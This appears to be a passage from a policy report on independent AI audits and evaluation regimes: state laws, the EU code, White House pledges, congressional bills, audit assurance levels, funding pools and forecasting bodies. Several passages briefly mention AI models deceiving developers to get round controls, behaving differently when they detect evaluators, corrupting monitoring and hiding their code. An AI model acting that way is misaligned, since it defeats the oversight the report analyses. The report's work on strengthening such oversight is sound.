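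An audit that finds problems doesn't appear to stop a release or oblige the developer to follow the recommendations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens can't sue under the act. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent, though a developer that writes its own summary can limit it.

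The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds the audit. In California, large developers must report publicly how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, though a developer could comply by reporting that none did.

Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An evaluator's finding often won't count as one. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. This exception is sensible, because good evaluators provoke bad behaviour all the time and the state would otherwise receive too many reports. But it also means the law might not require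 anyone to tell the state about even a very alarming test result.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that publicly claimed a model was safe after an evaluator had privately shown otherwise could be breaking this law, though a good-faith disagreement with the evaluator might protect it.

**The European Union.** A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, but there are two main exceptions. One is for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The other is for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026),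 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. (Casper is one of the co-authors, so he was already arguing for stronger outside evaluation before the Belfer study came out.)

Signatories send any available reports from their evaluators to the EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality. If a signatory decides that a risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. Because the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, it also decides, at least at first, how much an evaluator's bad result matters.

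The AI Act itself gives public authorities a stronger role. The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if it can't get enough information in other ways or wants to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. Of the four systems, only this one allows someone other than the developer to choose the assessor, as Gujarat's reformed audits did.

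### The White House's voluntary arrangement

The US government has relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to share powerful new models with the government before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that national security agencies could get early access to the models best at hacking, but that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

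The administration finished the detailed framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, still hadn't released it in September. On 9 September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government can fairly keep some test results secret because a list of a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker, but that is a much weaker reason for hiding the rules. Without the rules, the public can't tell what counts as a bad result or what officials are supposed to do about one.

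The Accord on Super Intelligence came at the end of September. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted straight away that it raised questions about enforcement. The White House task force that handles the accord adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The accord set no deadlines for its commitments until the task force met the six signatories on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to several dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

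- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a reasonable priority after the attack on Hugging Face.

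These pledges are voluntary, and the companies choose their own auditors. The published schedule covers when the companies will hire auditors, but not when the auditors must finish or whether they must publish anything. A company that hadn't started looking would have four weeks to find an auditor, which favours firms it already knows. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps name evaluators that already work with them. An auditor that finds a serious problem would most likely report it first to the company's own board committee, and the schedule doesn't specify what the committee must do next.

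### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger rules. In mid-September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That could have cancelled Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

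By 4 December there were three main proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mostly in who does the testing and what a model must pass:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
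|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | Models must meet government safety standards | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | Yes | No | No |

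The SAFE AI Act would change the most for outside evaluators. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model to itself. The commerce secretary could block a model after a bad result. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to keep people meaningfully involved in its research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give them a reason to fix problems even without an official order.

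These evaluators would depend on politicians, as the existing government institutes do. The commerce secretary could face pressure to approve a popular American model, or to be stricter with a company that had fallen out with the president. The two bills that use independent verifiers would somewhat reduce politicians' influence over the tests. But if developers could choose among competing verifiers, they might look for a lenient one, as bond issuers did.

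Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but think its biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028, several months after the first Illinois audits are due.

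They also suggest that the MONITOR Act would largely put the administration's current approach into law. This is hard to reconcile with an order that gave the government no power to block a launch. Perhaps companies already treat an official objection as almost a veto, but they could stop at any time, whereas a licensing law would bind them.

None of the three is close to becoming law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the full text is still only a discussion draft. Trahan's bill has lost Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original version, though she says they are still talking. The idea of independent verification dates back at least to June, when it appeared in a discussion draft (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Great American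 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

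## Which arrangements would make outside assessments credible?

The most credible arrangement would probably have developers pay into a common pool that chooses their assessors. A small statutory body would oversee the pool, publish forecasts about AI and score those forecasts. Nobody has tried this for AI. The case for it rests largely on pollution audits and budget forecasts, so its strength depends heavily on how closely those resemble AI assessments.

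### Where the comparisons break down

Budget forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right, but people who assess the risk of an AI catastrophe may never know. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is, so ten such years would give a reader almost no reason to prefer either estimate. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

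Scoring can still work for events that happen more often, such as security incidents or new test results. But AI has no equivalent of the statistics office that measures the deficit. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, including whether four of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise. The outcomes of those four questions depended largely on how OpenAI rated its own models, and one was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Someone other than the developer would have to settle the outcomes as well as make the forecasts.

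Fiscal forecasters, like AI assessors, rely on confidential information, such as tax records and unannounced policies. A legal right to data like theirs would suit AI assessors well. However, any economist can build a rival growth forecast from public statistics, while nobody outside a developer can redo an assessment based on its private training records. To check such an assessment, a second team with the same access would have to repeat some of the work.

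Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the expertise and data needed to build AI tests is in the private sector. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility had a similar problem in 2010, when it took over the Treasury's model and kept relying on civil servants. But unlike those civil servants, many AI experts own shares in the companies whose systems they would help assess.

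The small number of developers is a bigger problem. Gujarat's trial had 473 plants, while only six companies signed the White House accord. If an auditor worked equally for all six and had no other clients, each would supply 17% of its fees. Other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. A cap on any one client's share of fees therefore can't do much in AI, so it matters more that the client doesn't choose the auditor.

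AI tests also go out of date much faster than chimney probes. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a law that prescribed particular tests could be obsolete before the first audit. The law could instead specify who chooses the assessor, who pays and what the public sees, and leave the methods to the assessors. Britain took this approach with the OBR, and the Treasury may not dictate its forecasting methods.

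### Five designs compared

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Publication | Skill | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contracts with disclosure | Developer | Developer, donors or the evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Developer can often redact | High, but few people | Developers |
| Accredited private auditors | Developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract or law | Could follow a standard format | Tested before accreditation | Developers |
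| Common pool | The pool's administrator | Developers, through a fee | Legal right, with an arbitrator | Rules set in advance | Tested before accreditation | Lobbying over the fee and the rules |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Mostly voluntary at present | Officials decide | Strong on classified threats | Ministers |
| Statutory body with a multi-year budget | The body itself; parliament helps choose its head | Developers or taxpayers | Legal right | Legal duty, including its own errors | Would need time to build | Parliament and government |

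**Voluntary contracts** are quick to arrange, and disclosure helps readers who know how to use it. But the evaluator still depends on the developer for practical things. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens on credits that OpenAI paid for. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups which designed their tests but didn't control the computing, funding and model access were at most partly independent. The sample is small, but the finding makes sense, because an evaluator that buys its own tokens can repeat an unwelcome test without asking anyone.

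**Accredited auditors** would have to prove their competence first. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a market in which licensed verifiers compete and companies opt in, partly to gain legal clarity. Accreditation could help with the weaknesses in quality and skills that DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* identifies in the British market. It wouldn't deal with the conflict of interest, though, since the rating agencies that gave AAA grades to bad mortgage securities also had official status.

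A common pool would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. The industry fee would be opt-in, which seems a mistake because a company expecting a bad report could stay out.

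**A government institute** can use classified information about pathogens and hacking, and it can be technically strong. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. However, its mandate changed twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Also, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the institute access before a release. A short law could require this disclosure at almost no cost.

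**A statutory body** would have the best protection from industry and ministers, but it would take years to build and might struggle to hire people who can test a new model in depth. It could instead oversee the pool and make forecasts, while the pool's evaluators do the testing and a government institute handles the classified parts.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, warns that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company. The public product may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Someone may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when other software breaks the job into steps. A company with a secure product may store its model weights (the numbers that make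 up a trained model) where a thief can reach them.

Their auditors would therefore examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Each report would state one of four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
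| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, company records and interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model and authority to look anywhere | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

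The levels would help readers tell a strict assessor from a lenient one. "We found no evidence of danger" means much less after three weeks of queries than after three years of full access, and the level would show readers the difference immediately.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon, but that now looks too optimistic. In its eleven-week study of Anthropic, METR had the records and interviews of a level 2 audit but never got to try the unreleased models.

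The rules for auditors borrow heavily from accounting. A lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the company, would sign the findings personally, and would have to wait before moving to or from a developer. Someone who had recently left a developer could still help as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. A non-profit modelled on the accounting oversight board would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

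The framework's weak point is who pays the auditor. It requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only from level 3 upward. At the two levels that were feasible or nearly so in January, the company could still choose and pay its auditor, and the main protections were disclosure and limits on the auditor's dependence. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They discuss levies, regulators, business customers and insurers as possible sources of payment, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence.

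Insurers are an appealing choice to pay for audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit, and the damage from the worst AI accidents could go far beyond it. Insurers are therefore probably better suited to paying for audits of ordinary failures, such as faulty software, than of catastrophic risks.

### Companies pay but don't choose

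In November 2026, Kalkar, Chowdhury, Schwartz and Waters proposed an answer to the payment question in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An assessment under their system would go roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an outside assessment, and the companies concerned pay a compulsory fee in advance.
2. Licensed evaluators bid for the work. Each submits a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence required.
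3. A committee rules out bids that fall short on skill or security, and then picks one by rotation or competition. The company can object only if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
4. A company that doesn't want to hand over some information must suggest an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator decides, and the decision is binding.
5. The company responds to the findings and fixes what it can, and the evaluator retests the system.
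6. The fund pays at agreed milestones. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

"Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents. Voluntary contracts could adopt this rule immediately. The company and the licensing body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if needed to enforce a correction. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits.

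The public statement might contain less than METR publishes now, so readers would depend heavily on the licensing body. That body would review a random sample of assessments, the highest-stakes ones, and any that drew credible complaints. It could order more testing at the evaluator's expense or stop giving the evaluator new work.

The design resembles Gujarat's successful reform, except that Gujarat assigned auditors at random, whereas here a committee would usually choose among bids. Evaluators would therefore have a reason to please the committee. That is better than having to please the developer, but drawing lots among the qualified bidders would be simpler and harder to influence. With only three qualified teams, each would return to the same developer about a third of the time, but the developer could neither arrange nor prevent this.

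Companies that pay a compulsory fee can still have some influence over it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies pay to help fund the US Food and Drug Administration, but the industry renegotiates those fees with the agency every five years. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies out of the fund's governance. Tech Policy Press, by contrast, recommends an independent non-profit that seeks input from industry, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool money. Companies could reasonably advise on technical requirements, as long as they have no vote on who assesses them.

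The two proposals also differ on what an assessment should cover. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular system in a particular use, because a model that drafts emails safely may be unfit to screen job applicants. Brundage and colleagues want a judgement of the whole company. The company-wide approach seems better for catastrophic risks, since a developer may use its most dangerous model only internally, but the narrower approach makes more sense for a hiring tool. Kalkar and her colleagues belong to organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain work if the rules covered everyday uses, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour one payment method over another.

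### What a small levy would buy

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would have raised $17 million, or $68 million over a year if quarterly revenue stayed the same. The table compares this with the budgets of evaluators and oversight bodies, converting pounds at $1.33. The figures for the three established public bodies are approximate and come from 2024 or 2025.

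| | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone | $68 million |
| AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage founded (target) | $6.5 million |
| Meta's Oversight Board (initial funding, spread over six years) | $22 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million ($88 million) |
| OBR | £5 million ($7 million) |
| CBO | $70 million |
| US accounting oversight board | $400 million |

So one developer could fund an organization the size of the CBO with a thousandth of its revenue. At the prices estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a year's work of one continuous audit ($5 million), four level 2 audits ($1.5 million each) and ten level 1 audits ($600,000 each) would cost $17 million, or one quarter's levy. The remaining $51 million of the year's levy could pay for repeat tests, better methods and a forecasting body.

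The cost estimates may be too low. The tokens alone for METR's Hugging Face inquiry cost more than the low estimate for an entire level 1 audit. If each of the 15 audits used that many tokens on top of its estimated cost, the total would rise by $6 million, which the levy could still easily cover.

A less obvious drawback of a percentage levy is that AI revenue is hard to predict. In a survey analysed by Epoch AI, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so a fund that had planned on the forecast would have had nearly twice the money it expected. A fall in revenue would be much worse, because evaluators might have to abandon work halfway.

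The other drawback is a conflict of interest. If an assessment delayed a release and cost the developer a tenth of its quarterly revenue, the fund would lose $1.7 million. It would be better to set the budget first, for several years, and then divide the bill among the developers, roughly as the accounting oversight board already does. The fund would then get the same amount whether or not its evaluators approved a release.

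Staffing is probably a tighter limit than money. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. At that rate, about $464,000 per person per year, $68 million would employ about 146 people for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised safety organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff between them in January.

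### An AI forecasting body

The most ambitious version of a forecasting body comes from the economist Jason Abaluck, whose *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) would give a set of AI models read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of particular disasters over periods from one month to a year if the developer carried on as planned. An estimate above some threshold would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, and the developer could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a set period.

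Each forecast would have to be as precise as a betting contract. One of Abaluck's examples specifies the model and its safeguards, a minimum of a million deaths, the deadline, the part of the world and the role the model must have played. The models making these forecasts would also forecast more common events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security incidents, so that people could check the models' track record.

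The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The median forecasters in the 2025 survey gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to the three increases in OpenAI's risk ratings that had a clear answer. All three happened:

$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2 + (1-0.30)^2 + (1-0.65)^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

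Someone who knew nothing could have answered 50% every time and scored 0.25, slightly better than the forecasters did. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, though. A body that gave each of 100 unrelated events a 30% probability would be much easier to check, because about 21 to 39 of them should happen if it was right.

A good record of forecasting common events, such as test scores, is only weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the chance of a rare disaster. The same survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But the forecasters' revenue predictions were far too low, and they underestimated how soon AI would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

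Abaluck's trigger would also make some of the most important forecasts impossible to score, because if a forecast of disaster leads to a pause, nobody finds out what would have happened without one. If a forecast could halt a company, the company would also have a strong reason to hide things from the forecaster. Abaluck proposes severe penalties for concealment, but admits it would be hard to stop AI models from hiding their own code.

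A forecasting body could start without the trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. A statutory body could publish forecasts every year, score the old ones and explain its errors, as the OBR does. It might separate errors caused by new safeguards from misjudgements of what models could do or how people would use them. After a few years, lawmakers could better judge whether any of its forecasts should have legal force.

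The human forecasters will also be needed for a while. In June, Abaluck found that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but still worse than people with a proven forecasting record. A body that used both models and human forecasters could publish their forecasts side by side.

### Leaks, delays and other objections

The cost is small for a company like Anthropic, but a start-up might find even a level 1 audit too expensive. A sliding fee would help, as would a revenue threshold like the $500 million in Illinois's law. Under a 0.1% levy, a company at that threshold would pay $500,000 a year. Its assessment could cost more than that, in which case the largest developers would subsidise smaller ones.

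**Leaks** are a more serious worry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. This is a good reason not to concentrate access in one place. The pool's administrator wouldn't need to see any model, and evaluators could work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, and take away only their findings. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tests, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

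**Delay** would be a problem if every model needed a full audit before release, since a level 2 audit takes months and new models arrive about every two months. To limit it, an auditor can review a company's security and decision-making once or twice a year, run a shorter test before a major release, and use software to watch for changes in between. Each finding should expire when the system changes enough to undermine it. Some delay would remain, but assessments are usually meant to delay a release when the results are bad.

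**Checklist testing** is harder to prevent. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes. Evaluators need the freedom to choose their methods and to follow up unexpected results that weren't in the plan. The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues would help, because it reserves money for repeat tests that neither companies nor the original evaluators can veto.

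Even a good test can fail if the model can detect who is testing it. Researchers at Transluce found in August that models behaved differently depending on who they seemed to be talking to, although the effects were small on average. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this wouldn't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators could combine this sampling with tests that look for problems in advance, but neither method would fully solve the problem.

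**Too few people** are qualified to assess AI systems, and Chiodo's standard would make the shortage worse. He thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in the missing roles. The pool could train academics, combine specialists from several organisations and pay enough to compete for staff. It would also need to test evaluators' skill. Forensic laboratories sometimes include test cases in ordinary work without telling the examiner, and Kalkar and colleagues propose doing the same with AI evaluators. Until there are more good evaluators, it would make sense to do fewer assessments and concentrate on the largest developers.

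Embedded evaluators may also grow fond of the people they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and end up reluctant to criticise their new friends. Moving evaluators to a different company after a year or so would reduce this, though some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost. A pool could arrange such moves far more easily than an evaluator that has to negotiate its own access.

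**State capture** may be the hardest objection to answer, because a president or minister could still gain control of a pool that developers can't influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have already weakened the independence of American federal agencies. Congress could avoid part of this problem by making the forecasting body a legislative agency, like the CBO, outside the president's control. Such an agency could publish forecasts but not enforce rules, so the power to block a model would have to stay with another body.

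Congress could also abolish it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* recounts how Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s during a push for smaller government. A multi-year budget would make quiet cuts harder, but Congress could still repeal the law.

An international body would depend less on any one government, but states would still influence it. They appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, for instance, and Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* treats independence from states and independence from industry as separate problems. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of a body that combines several independent risk models, as the UN's climate panel does, but noted that panel's limits as a way of governing. Brundage and colleagues suggest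 letting several governments appoint and remove the members of the body that inspects auditors. That would make the body harder for one government to take over, but probably slower to set up.
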